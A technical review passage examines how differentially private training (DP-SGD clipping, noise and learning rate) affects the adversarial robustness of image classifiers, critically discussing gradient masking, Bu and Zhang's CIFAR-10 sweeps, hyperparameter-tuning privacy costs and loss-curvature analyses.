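Boenisch and colleagues then looked for settings that would cause masking on purpose while keeping accuracy, in their words, "relatively high". They settled on three versions of the custom network, all with σ = 2:

| Custom network | Passes through the data | Carlini-Wagner distance | Boundary attack, l2 size 1 | Boundary attack, l2 size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
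| Ordinary | 50 | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| C = 5 | 50 | 1.34 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| C = 6 | 40 | 1.64 | 80.7% | 95.2% |
| C = 7 | 20 | 1.82 | 82.7% | 99.8% |

The success rate of PGD levelled off on all three models, even when the attacker took more steps or made larger changes to the input. The boundary attack did at least as well as PGD, and adversarial examples made on one of the three models transferred unusually well to the others. Most of the models' gradients were zero, and the rest were extremely large.

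The Carlini-Wagner attack eventually fooled all three networks on every image, so Boenisch and colleagues count the fourth check as passed. But the distances in the table show that masking had weakened this attack too. Under it, all three networks appeared more robust than the ordinary one, although the boundary attack fooled them on at least 80% of images with changes no longer than 1. For the network with C = 7, some of the images that the Carlini-Wagner attack produced were entirely black, which for a typical digit takes a change with an l2 length of about 9. Boenisch and colleagues note that this can happen when no smaller change will fool a model, but here the boundary attack needed a change of no more than 2 for 99.8% of images. A success rate of 100% is therefore weak evidence against masking unless the size of the changes is also plausible.

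Jesse Cresswell's *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* misquotes the result for the network with C = 5. It cites Boenisch and colleagues for examples in which DP-SGD raised the success rate of membership inference from 19% to 95%. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is exactly what differential privacy limits. The figures are actually success rates for the boundary attack, which alters test images, at an l2 size of 1. The 19% is for an ordinary network, and the 95% is for the network with C = 5, which the researchers had picked for its masked gradients. The private network with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 had a rate of 21.6%.

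### Equal privacy, unequal robustness

For a given batch size and number of steps, the privacy guarantee depends on σ, not C, because the noise grows in proportion to C. Networks in the first table with the same σ are therefore equally private, but they differ greatly in robustness. With σ = 1.3, the custom network's Carlini-Wagner distance was 1.37 at C = 1 and 0.45 at C = 10.

Extra privacy reduced the distance much less than a higher clipping norm did. Raising σ from 1.3 to 3 at C = 1 reduced the distance only from 1.37 to 1.24. The LeNet followed the same pattern, with its distance falling by 0.05 when σ increased and by 0.23 when C increased. Since the learning rate stayed at 0.05 throughout, a tenfold increase in C added ten times as much noise to every update. Much of the fragility in these experiments thus came from combining a high clipping norm with an unchanged learning rate, which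 private training does not require. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* later searched such settings systematically.

At C = 1, the private custom network looked more robust than the ordinary one, with a distance of 1.37 against 1.20. Masking is an unlikely explanation, because the boundary attack gave broadly similar results. At an l2 size of 2, it fooled the private network on 70.9% of images and the ordinary one on 83.2%. At a size of 1, the rates were nearly equal. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that private training reduces robustness. That conclusion fits the LeNet's Carlini-Wagner distances and every network with heavy noise and a high C, but not the custom network at C = 1.

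The runs without noise are a reason to be cautious about this advantage. Clipping at C = 10 alters far fewer gradients than clipping at C = 1, so if clipping were responsible, its effect should be weaker at C = 10. Yet the custom network's distance was 1.38 at C = 10 and 1.41 at C = 1, both well above the 1.20 from ordinary training. On the LeNet the distances were 1.12 and 1.11, both below the 1.21 from ordinary training. Something other than the amount of clipping seems to separate these runs from ordinary training. It could be a difference between the two software optimizers or chance, since the tables give one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction between a private network and an ordinary one may therefore mean little. The fall from 1.37 to 0.45 is much too large to dismiss in the same way.

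## Can a private model be more robust than an ordinary one?

Boenisch and colleagues found that equally private networks could differ greatly in robustness, depending on the clipping norm. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2023), Bu and Zhang argue that some settings make a private model at least as robust as an ordinary one. They suggest that earlier studies found private models fragile because of poorly chosen clipping norms and learning rates, rather than privacy itself.

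### A sweep of learning rates

Their main experiment uses CIFAR-10 and takes its set-up from Tramèr and Boneh's *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020). SimCLR, a network that has already learned general visual features from unlabelled public photographs, converts each image into a list of numbers. DP-SGD then trains only the last layer, a linear classifier that takes those numbers as input.

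For the sweep, Bu and Zhang used a variant of DP-SGD that rescales every example's gradient to length 1, even if it was shorter. This removes the clipping norm C as a setting, leaving the learning rate to tune. Every private run had ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack was 20-step PGD with an l∞ perturbation size of r = 2/255, or about 0.008.

| Learning rate | Private, clean | Private, robust | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust |
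|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.36% | 75.45% | – | – |
| 1/128 | 87.33% | 78.92% | – | – |
| 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% | – | – |
| 1/32 | 90.76% | 80.96% | 94.23% | 79.32% |
| 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| 1/8 | 92.50% | 72.77% | 94.38% | 74.18% |
| 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% | 94.60% | 55.87% |
| 1 | – | – | 94.39% | 46.00% |
| 2 | – | – | 94.21% | 41.75% |
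| 4 | – | – | 93.84% | 45.21% |

All the private models have the same privacy guarantee, because the learning rate only rescales a gradient that is already private. Raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 increases their clean accuracy by about 3 points but reduces their robust accuracy by 54 points. A researcher who looked only at clean accuracy would choose 1/2 for both private and ordinary models. Robust accuracy would then be 27% for the private model and 56% for the ordinary one, so private training would appear to greatly reduce robustness.

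The most robust private model beats the most robust ordinary one by 1.5 points, but its clean accuracy is almost 5 points lower. The paper gives only one figure per setting, but where it reports the same set-up more than once, the figures differ by at most about 0.2 points, so the small lead is probably real.

The private model's advantage grows under a stronger attack. Bu and Zhang reused the settings that did best at r = 2/255 and raised the perturbation size to 4/255. The private model at ε = 2 had 68.85% accuracy under this attack, and the ordinary model had 53.56%. Under an l2 attack of size 0.5, with settings tuned against a smaller l2 attack, the figures were 71.99% and 63.32%. Neither model was tuned for these larger attacks, and a lower learning rate for the ordinary model might have narrowed the gap.

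### Small steps, not just a small clipping norm

Bu and Zhang recommend a small clipping norm with a large learning rate. The arithmetic of DP-SGD suggests a simpler description. When C is so small that clipping shortens nearly every gradient, the whole update is

learning rate × C × (sum of unit-length gradients + noise of standard deviation σ),

divided by the batch size. Halving C and doubling the learning rate changes nothing, so only their product matters. This is why the most robust settings lie along a diagonal when Bu and Zhang plot robust accuracy against the two settings.

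The settings that they list for their robust models mostly have a product of 1/64 or 1/32. At ε = 4, for example, the learning rate was 1/2 and C was 1/16. The settings that Tramèr and Boneh had chosen for clean accuracy were a learning rate of 4 and C = 0.1, which gives a product of 0.4, at least 12 times larger. That pairing fits the description "small clipping norm, large learning rate" perfectly well, but at ε = 2 it produced a model with only 33% robust accuracy at r = 2/255. The robust models took much smaller steps. (One listed setting, for the ε = 2 model under l∞ attack, has a product of 1/4. In the sweep, a step that size gave 58% rather than 81%, so the entry is probably a misprint.)

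The same reasoning fits the fragile networks that Boenisch and colleagues trained with a high C, but it does not apply to every optimizer. RMSprop and Adam divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When C is small, it multiplies both the update and that average, so C cancels and only the learning rate matters.

A very small C can also reduce accuracy on the hardest classes. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that small clipping norms suppressed the gradients of these classes most during fine-tuning of a small vision transformer on photographs of 397 kinds of scene. Larger norms improved accuracy on those classes.

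Noise also reduces robustness, particularly when the steps are large. With Tramèr and Boneh's settings held fixed, robust accuracy at r = 2/255 was 33% at ε = 2, 58% at ε = 4 and 69% at ε = 8. With the robust settings, it was 81%, 83% and 83%. Bu and Zhang state that the privacy budget affects robustness less than the settings do. This is true of their small-step models, but with large steps, lowering ε from 8 to 2 cut robust accuracy by more than half.

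Their results also help reconcile the earlier studies with their own. In one comparison, they chose the settings that gave each kind of model its highest clean accuracy, then attacked the resulting models at r = 4/255. The ordinary model kept 12.0% accuracy, while the private models kept 1.6% at ε = 2, 5.3% at ε = 4 and 4.3% at ε = 8. Anyone who tunes for clean accuracy, as most people do, may well end up with a private model that is less robust than an ordinary one.

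### A classifier with one number to learn

To explain how private training could improve robustness, Bu and Zhang analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. The two classes are equally common, and each input has d coordinates. Every coordinate has mean θ and standard deviation Ks in the positive class, and mean −θ and standard deviation s in the negative class. K is greater than 1, so the positive class is more spread out.

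The classifier adds up the coordinates and an intercept b, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Training learns only b, because the weights on the coordinates are fixed at 1. Equal weights are the best choice with or without an attack, since the coordinates are interchangeable.

An attacker with an l∞ limit of r shifts every coordinate by r towards the other class. This has the same effect as moving the class means from ±θ to ±(θ − r), so the error under attack is

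½ Φ((b − d(θ − r)) / (√d · s)) + ½ Φ(−(b + d(θ − r)) / (K√d · s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term covers mistakes on the negative class and the second covers mistakes on the positive class. Setting r = 0 gives the error without an attack.

Let b₀ be the intercept with the lowest clean error and bᵣ the intercept with the lowest error under an attack of size r. The attacker shifts points in both classes by the same distance, but that distance spans more standard deviations in the negative class because it is more compact. The best defence is to lower b, which gives the negative class more room, so bᵣ falls steadily as r grows.

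The benefit can be very small. Bu and Zhang illustrate their theory with K = 4, s = 0.2 and θ = 1. In two dimensions, the formulas give b₀ ≈ 1.09, and bᵣ ≈ 1.00 for r = 0.075. Moving the intercept from b₀ to bᵣ cuts the error under attack from 0.42% to 0.36% and raises the clean error from 0.19% to 0.21%.

Clipping changes how strongly each class pushes the intercept b, which positive examples raise and negative examples lower. According to Bu and Zhang, the spread-out positive class has larger gradients at bᵣ, so ordinary training moves the boundary from there towards b₀. If C is small enough, every clipped gradient has length C. Because the two classes are the same size, their pushes then cancel and training can settle at bᵣ.

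This argument shows that private training could stop at the robust intercept bᵣ, but not that it will. If every gradient has length C after clipping, the clipped gradients cancel at bᵣ, but with the usual logistic loss they also cancel at any other intercept where all the gradients are longer than C before clipping. The argument also leaves out the noise, on the grounds that it averages to zero. In a simulation with noise, the private intercept did land close to the robust optimum for r = 0.075, though at ε = 15, which is a weak privacy guarantee.

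By Theorem 2, if private training produces an intercept below b₀, there is some perturbation size r* at which no linear classifier is more robust than the private one. This is because bᵣ falls continuously from b₀ without limit as r grows, so it passes through every lower value, including the private intercept. The proof doesn't depend on privacy, so the same is true of any intercept below b₀, however it was obtained. Also, r* may not be a size that matters in practice. If r* is large enough, the "most robust" classifier answers "negative" to nearly everything and is wrong about half the time.

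Theorem 3 fixes the attack size r in advance. It assumes that the private intercept lies between bᵣ and b₀, and that

((K² + 1) / 2K) · r < |θ − r| + |θ|.

For K = 4 and θ = 1, the second condition holds whenever r is below 0.64. The private classifier is then more robust than the most accurate linear classifier. Any intercept with better clean accuracy has worse robust accuracy, so the private classifier is Pareto optimal in this sense. Both theorems also hold for l2 attacks after r is divided by √d.

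The theorems therefore prove that a private classifier is robust if it is in the right place, but they assume that private training puts it there. They compare it with the most accurate classifier, which ordinary training may not find because it usually minimizes a smooth loss rather than the error itself. The analysis also fixes the weights, so it excludes any harm that noise might do by enlarging them. Xu and Chen object that the assumptions behind this analysis and others like it do not readily extend to neural networks. Their theory of a two-layer network predicts that noise makes adversarial errors worse.

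### Training more than the last layer

Bu and Zhang also trained small convolutional networks, without public features, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The private networks used the settings that Tramèr and Boneh had used for high clean accuracy, and the ordinary networks used the same settings with a tenth of the learning rate.

The table shows the results of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at an l∞ size of 4/255.

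| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.24% | 97.77% | 89.75% | 53.41% |
| Private, ε = 2 | 98.01% | 95.63% | 85.95% | 67.13% |
| Private, ε = 4 | 98.32% | 96.27% | 86.60% | 70.84% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 98.50% | 97.06% | 86.74% | 73.71% |

The Fashion-MNIST result is the best evidence for Bu and Zhang's position outside the linear setting. The private networks lead by at least 13 points without being tuned for robustness. However, the ordinary network was not tuned for robustness either, and on CIFAR-10 such tuning made a very large difference to both kinds of model.

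On MNIST, the private networks did slightly worse. At ε = 2, the gap widened from 1.2 points without an attack to 4.4 points under PGD at r = 16/255, in the same direction as the 2020 results of Tursynbek and colleagues. At ε = 8, however, the private network did better under the same attack, with 86% against 82%. These figures don't fit the claim that private models are consistently more robust on MNIST.

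The largest networks give the least encouraging results. Bu and Zhang used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, and the task was to decide whether the person was smiling. They started from two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and a vision transformer with 6 million. They trained each one with and without privacy, then attacked the resulting models using PGD at an l∞ size of 2/255.

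| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Transformer, clean | Transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.91% | 1.19% | 92.87% | 0.08% |
| Private, ε = 2 | 80.10% | 1.26% | 92.30% | 1.42% |
| Private, ε = 4 | 85.10% | 0.47% | 92.33% | 2.02% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 88.48% | 1.03% | 92.09% | 10.35% |

Bu and Zhang conclude that the private models are almost as robust as the ordinary ones, if not more so. But almost every model here scores about 2% or less on a task with two possible answers, where random guessing would score 50%. At r = 4/255 none of them exceeds 0.01%, and when all the models fail, we can learn very little about the effect of privacy by comparing them.

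The difference between the two models is clearer under a milder attack. Under APGD with an l2 size of 0.25, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 66% accuracy and the private one kept 57% at ε = 8, a gap of 9 points compared with 3 on clean images. Bu and Zhang note that they did not search carefully for robust settings on CelebA, so it is unknown whether a search would close the gap for a fully trained private network of this size.

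Xu and Chen provide a weak test of the advice on clipping. They trained their CIFAR-10 network with C = 0.1 and tried various learning rates, and PGD still fooled it on nearly every image. A small clipping norm was evidently not enough, but they did not report tuning the learning rate for robustness.

### What did the attacks change?

The CIFAR-10 scores are surprisingly high for models not trained to resist attacks. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) tested another ordinary linear classifier on SimCLR features. It correctly classified 86.65% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.13% under PGD at r = 4/255. Bu and Zhang's ordinary model still classified 53.56% correctly at the same attack size. The two studies trained their SimCLR networks differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

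One possible explanation is that Bu and Zhang's attack altered the extracted features instead of the pixels. Their description of the CIFAR-10 experiments does not specify which. Altering the features would be easy, because a program that trains only the last layer can compute them once and store them. The attack would then face a linear classifier, against which a single step works nearly as well as many. The results for the robust settings roughly fit this pattern. The ε = 2 model kept 69.7% accuracy under the single-step attack and 68.9% under PGD. On CelebA, where the attack clearly had to pass through a deep network, the private ResNet-18 at ε = 8 kept 29% under the single-step attack and 1% under PGD.

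This evidence is only suggestive. With the settings tuned for clean accuracy, the single-step attack and PGD also differed by 10 points on CIFAR-10. But if the attack did change features, the main results concern how far the linear layer's boundary lies from stored feature vectors. An attacker who alters a photograph can move its features much further than r, so the private model's advantage might disappear.

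Gradient masking is a separate concern because every attack Bu and Zhang ran follows gradients: the single-step attack, PGD, a close relative of PGD, and APGD. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as two versions of APGD, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. Square Attack only queries the model and uses no gradients, so it can expose masking, as the boundary attack did for Boenisch and colleagues. Bu and Zhang ran neither Square Attack nor the boundary attack, and they did not try adversarial examples generated on another model.

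Even so, masking probably doesn't explain the robustness of the CIFAR-10 models. The private and ordinary classifiers used the same SimCLR network, so any masking in that network should have affected both. The private model's accuracy also fell to about 1% when r reached 16/255, with no sign of a plateau.

The private model tuned for clean accuracy does show a plateau. At ε = 2, its accuracy was 9.49% under l2 attacks of both size 1 and size 2, while the corresponding ordinary model fell from 0.98% to 0.07%. If masking caused this plateau, it made the fragile private model look slightly more robust than it was. On Fashion-MNIST, plain PGD overestimated the ordinary network's robustness more than the private network's. Switching to APGD lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 11 points and that of the private network at ε = 2 by less than 3.

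### Would small steps help without privacy?

The robustness of the ordinary models in the CIFAR-10 sweep also fell from nearly 80% to less than 46% as the learning rate rose. Small steps may therefore protect robustness whether or not training is private. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues studied this in ordinary training in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned 231 vision transformers using seven methods, one of which trained only the last layer, and measured robustness repeatedly during fine-tuning.

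Robust accuracy first rose with clean accuracy, then fell while clean accuracy kept improving. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, robust accuracy under PGD with r = 1/255 reached about 25% after about 400 steps and had fallen to about 10% by the end of training. Li and colleagues suggest that a model first adapts the general features it already has, and later learns details of the new data that are predictive but easy to disturb. A private model trained in small steps may stop before this later stage.

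Other settings also affect robustness. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) searched over learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size in ordinary training. It found combinations that gave more robustness than leading defences to attacks made without access to the model's parameters.

A fair test would compare a private model with an ordinary one whose training stopped at the same clean accuracy. Bu and Zhang came closest to this by plotting the clean and robust accuracy of both kinds of model at successive points in training, with ε = 8 and r = 4/255. They call the private models Pareto optimal because no single ordinary model beat all of them on both measures. That condition is too weak, because it could hold even if each private model lost to some ordinary model on both measures. Pareto optimality requires at least one private model that no ordinary model beats on both.

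No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated or directly refuted the CIFAR-10 sweep. *DeMem* (2024) notes that many experiments have found a conflict between privacy and robustness, but that nobody has proved it inevitable.

### The privacy cost of choosing settings

On this evidence, robust private training depends on finding the right step size. The stated ε covers one training run, but a search for it trains many models on the same data and keeps the best. Papernot and Steinke (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that the choice of settings can reveal private information. They trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial data points and tuned one setting to maximize accuracy. Adding eight outliers changed the best value of that setting, so someone who saw only the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

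Making every run in the search private limits this leak, but the privacy budgets add up. In the worst case, trying m settings and keeping the best uses m times the budget of one run. The CIFAR-10 sweep tried eight learning rates with private training, so adding the budgets would turn ε = 2 per run into ε = 16 in total. Searching over both C and the learning rate would take even more runs.

Papernot and Steinke reduce the cost by making the number of runs random:

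1. Draw the number of runs from a suitable probability distribution and keep it secret.
2. For each run, pick one of the candidate settings at random and train a private model with it.
3. Release only the best model and its settings.

An observer then cannot tell how many runs the best one was chosen from. When δ = 0, one choice of distribution only doubles ε, regardless of the average number of runs. But the most likely number of runs is one, so the search may end after a single setting. For realistic private training, they warn that ε "may double or even triple". *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) reduces the privacy loss further by tuning on a random subset of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the full dataset.

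CIFAR-10 and the other datasets here are public, so Bu and Zhang's search for settings exposed no private data. A hospital training on patients' scans would have to count such a search against its privacy budget, or tune on similar public images and hope that the best settings carried over. The loss of robustness might be modest. If tuning doubled the privacy loss, a total budget of ε = 8 would allow about ε = 4 for each run. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with robust settings, reducing ε from 8 to 4 lowered robust accuracy at r = 2/255 from 83.0% to 82.5%.

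## How do clipping and noise change the decision boundary?

Private training can produce fairly robust models or very fragile ones, depending on the clipping norm, the noise multiplier and the learning rate. Researchers have suggested several reasons for the fragility. Noise may build up in the weights, clipping may keep the model from learning unusual examples, and the loss may become more sharply curved. Private training may also leave the model undertrained. The evidence comes mostly from small image classifiers and from models simple enough to analyse by hand.

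### Noise left in the weights

In the MNIST set-up of Tursynbek and colleagues (learning rate 0.05, σ = 1.3, C = 1 and batches of 256), the privacy noise moves each weight by about 0.00025 per step. After 11,700 steps, a typical weight has drifted by

0.05 × 1.3 / 256 × √11,700 ≈ 0.027,

if nothing pulls it back. That sounds small, but the weights of a neural network are small too. Each unit in the LeNet's largest layer has 800 inputs, and PyTorch, the software the team used, by default starts such weights at random values with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The accumulated noise would be slightly larger than that.

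A hypothetical linear classifier illustrates what such noise can do. Suppose each input has 784 features and only the first is useful. The classifier gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, then predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum, or score. An input whose first feature is 1 and whose other features are 0 has a score of 1.

The l2 distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The l∞ distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Both distances are 1 here. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the 783 useless weights:

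- The length of the weight vector rises to √(1 + 783 × 0.1²) ≈ 2.97, so the l2 distance falls to about 0.34.
- The average absolute value of this noise is about 0.08, so the absolute weights now add up to 1 + 783 × 0.08 ≈ 63.5. The l∞ distance falls to about 0.016.

The score is still 1, and the classifier will still get most clean inputs right if the useless features vary little. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.016 in every feature would typically move the score by only about 0.05, because they mostly cancel. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight moves the score by a full point.

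The harm comes from the weights on useless directions. Doubling every weight would double both the score and the number it is divided by, so the boundary would not move. Xu and Chen argue that growing weight norms make private networks more vulnerable, but for a linear boundary that is true only if the useless weights grow relative to the useful ones.

The published distances for the LeNet show little sign of the effect in the example. There, noise raises the ratio of the l2 distance to the l∞ distance from 1 to about 21, because the weights spread over many more features. In the averages that Tursynbek and colleagues report, the ratio is 12.8 for the ordinary network and 12.6 for the private one, so the private network's gradients were apparently spread over no more pixels than the ordinary network's. One reason may be that a convolutional layer reuses the same few weights across the image,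 so the noise cannot act on each pixel independently. Noise could still change which patterns the network responds to, but the example probably exaggerates the damage, especially in the l∞ norm.

The networks of Boenisch and colleagues allow a better test, because the noise varied widely while the learning rate, batch size and number of steps stayed the same. The table sorts them by the accumulated noise predicted by the same formula. The distances are the l2 changes the Carlini-Wagner attack needed.

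| Predicted noise per weight | Settings | LeNet distance | Custom network distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ = 0, C = 1 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| 0 | σ = 0, C = 10 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| 0.03 | σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 0.04 | σ = 2, C = 1 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 0.07 | σ = 3, C = 1 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| 0.09 | σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 0.14 | σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.28 | σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
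| 0.44 | σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 0.66 | σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The distances fall almost steadily as the predicted noise rises. The main exception is the last custom network, one of the two on which PGD levelled off, so masked gradients may have distorted the result of this attack as well. Without noise, raising C from 1 to 10 changed almost nothing. Accumulated noise therefore explains the most fragile networks well. It explains much less in ordinary settings, where a predicted noise of 0.03 goes with a drop of only about 0.05, which could be chance.

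The prediction is also proportional to the learning rate. In Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 sweep, the least robust private model took steps 32 times as large as the most robust one, so it would have accumulated 32 times as much noise over the same number of steps. Noise can't fully explain the difference in robustness, since large steps also made the non-private models less robust.

### What pulls the weights back?

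If a weight drifts to a value that raises the loss, the gradient pushes it back. If each step removes a fraction a of the displacement, the drift levels off at roughly one step's noise divided by √(2a). With a = 0.5%, the drift is ten times the noise of a single step, or 0.0025 instead of 0.027.

Training does not correct the noise in some weights. In the linear example, if the useless features are zero in every training input, the gradient for their weights is zero, so training never removes the noise from those weights. An attacker can still change those features.

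Clipping also makes it harder for training to correct for noise. Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested clipping and noise separately in *Inference and Interference*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the noise needed for ε = 1 but without clipping, which gives no privacy, and the network reached the same test accuracy as with ordinary training. Clipping at C = 1 without noise lowered accuracy considerably, and combining the two lowered it further. Their explanation is that noise pushes the network away from a good solution, the gradients grow in response, and unclipped training uses those larger gradients to recover. Clipping weakens this recovery by limiting the size of the gradients.

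This would explain why Tursynbek and colleagues found tighter clipping less robust when they held the noise constant.

Watson and colleagues also moved a trained network's weights in 100 random directions. The loss rose rapidly every time, although it stayed almost flat along the line to another well-trained network. Noise in hundreds of thousands of dimensions or more will nearly always point in a harmful direction. Private networks ended up much farther from the origin than ordinary ones, in one case 1.7 times as far. These experiments support the account of how noise accumulates, but they don't show how much the noise helps an attacker, because they measured only loss and accuracy.

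### Examples that clipping holds back

Clipping reduces the influence of examples with large gradients, which are usually the ones the model still gets wrong. Without clipping, an example whose gradient has length 10 has 20 times the influence of one whose gradient has length 0.5. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, it has twice the influence. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* describes clipping as re-weighting the data towards easy examples.

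By re-weighting examples, clipping can change where training settles. Suppose nine common examples each push a weight up with strength 1 and one rare example pushes it down with strength 9. These pushes balance, so ordinary training stops there. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the rare example's push shrinks to 1 and the weight moves up, away from the value that would fit the rare example. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) shows that clipping can prevent training from converging to a stationary point for this kind of reason. It also reports that gradients in actual private training were distributed fairly symmetrically, in which case the distortions largely cancel. The overall bias may therefore be small, although a few rare examples could still be strongly affected.

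If clipping leaves some examples poorly learned, the damage should be clearer in individual images than in averages. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, some without privacy and some with it (ε = 3, δ = 10⁻⁵). For each test image, they computed the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how fast a tiny change to the image can raise the loss.

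Ordinary training produced one broad, roughly log-normal cluster of gradient lengths, while DP-SGD produced two clusters. The typical gradient under DP-SGD was far smaller than in the ordinary network, but one group of images had very large gradients. The pattern was similar on Fashion-MNIST. A private model could therefore be more robust than an ordinary one on most images but much more vulnerable to attack on a minority.

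Wu and colleagues attribute the group with large gradients to clipping. They cite Shamsabadi and Papernot (2023), who designed a loss function that gradually shifts emphasis to hard examples and includes a penalty to stop the weights from exploding. Some support comes from a modified clipping rule in *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022). The rule avoids giving small gradients a large weight, on the grounds that they are nearly at right angles to the batch average or even oppose it. Under this rule, the distribution moved slightly closer to that of ordinary training. But Wu and colleagues did not report a run with only clipping or only noise, so their histograms cannot separate the effects of clipping and noise.

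Larger weights alone could also produce two clusters. For example, a logistic classifier with a weight vector of length 1 might classify one image correctly with a score of 2 and misclassify another with a score of −0.5. The loss gradients then have lengths of about 0.12 and 0.62. Multiplying every weight by 5 changes these lengths to about 0.0002 and 4.6 but does not move the boundary. The first image now looks extremely safe and the second extremely exposed, although both are as far from the boundary as before. The length of the loss gradient is therefore a poor measure of how close an image lies to the boundary.

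### The local Lipschitz constant

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how much the network's internal features could change within a small region. If f(x) is the list of features that feeds the last layer, the local Lipschitz constant of an image x is the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

over all images x′ within a chosen l∞ distance. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the features, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel. A constant of 50 means that shifting pixels by up to 0.01 can change the features by at most 0.5 in total.

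The constant, L, limits how much an attacker can change the model's prediction scores. Let m be the predicted class's lead in score over a rival class, and W the largest absolute difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. An l∞ change of size r can reduce the lead by at most r·L·W, so the rival's score cannot exceed the predicted class's while r is below m/(L·W). This is a proof only if L is the true maximum, and Wu and colleagues estimated L with a search like PGD, which may miss the worst case.

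Wu and colleagues compared the constant with each image's certified radius, the largest l2 change that provably leaves the prediction the same under randomized smoothing. Smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and a more one-sided vote gives a larger radius. If the features barely move when the image changes, most of the noisy copies should get the same label. When the test images were grouped by certified radius, the logarithm of the average constant fell as the radius rose. For privately trained models, the constant tracked the radius more closely than the gradient length or the curvature of the loss did.

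The length of a model's input gradients can be a misleading measure of its robustness. One version of DP-CERT, a method for training private models to be robust, had much larger input gradients than the other versions and would have ranked last by that measure alone. But it had smaller Lipschitz constants and withstood the fast gradient sign method best.

### Curvature in the weights and in the input

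Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, studied how sharply the loss curves in logistic regression trained against an attacker. For an input x with label y = ±1 and weights θ, an attacker with an l2 limit of r can lower the score yxᵀθ by at most r‖θ‖. The loss under attack is therefore

ℓ(θ) = log(1 + eᵘ), where u = −yxᵀθ + r‖θ‖.

Write s for eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ) and v for −yx + rθ/‖θ‖. The gradient with respect to the weights is s·v. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

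s(1 − s)·vvᵀ + s·(r/‖θ‖)·(I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖²).

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so v = 0. It follows that yx = rθ/‖θ‖, which makes u = 0 and s = ½. The first term vanishes, leaving

(r / 2‖θ‖)·(I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖²).

The curvature is zero along θ and r/(2‖θ‖) in every direction perpendicular to it. Stronger attacks during training should therefore make the loss sharper, and longer weight vectors should make it flatter. Hayes and colleagues assume that a smaller clipping norm leads to shorter weight vectors, which would also make the loss sharper.

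The derivation assumes v = 0, so it applies only when the input's length equals r and the attacker can erase the input completely. If r is smaller, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and has no minimum. If r is larger, the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the formula is undefined. The general Hessian still contains the factor r/‖θ‖, so the formula may be qualitatively right, but it does not give the curvature of a realistic model.

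To test these predictions, Hayes and colleagues trained 2,500 logistic regression models on MNIST without noise, varying the attack size and clipping norm. The loss was flattest with weak attacks and a large clipping norm, as they expected. They then trained another 2,500 models, varying the attack size and privacy budget. Models with more privacy tended to have a sharper loss, and in both sets of models, those with a sharper loss tended to have lower test accuracy.

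The second sweep doesn't fit the formula well. Hayes and colleagues show that noise increases the upper bound on the expected length of the weight vector, and a longer vector should make the loss flatter. But in this sweep, more privacy, which requires more noise, made the loss sharper. Something other than the length of the weights must be responsible. Perhaps noisy training stops far from the minimum where the formula applies.

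These results concern the curvature of the loss in the weights, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. An attacker changes the input, not the weights. Wu and colleagues cite Hayes and colleagues for the claim that private training makes decision boundaries less smooth, but the models in the sweeps have a flat boundary between any two classes, however curved their loss is.

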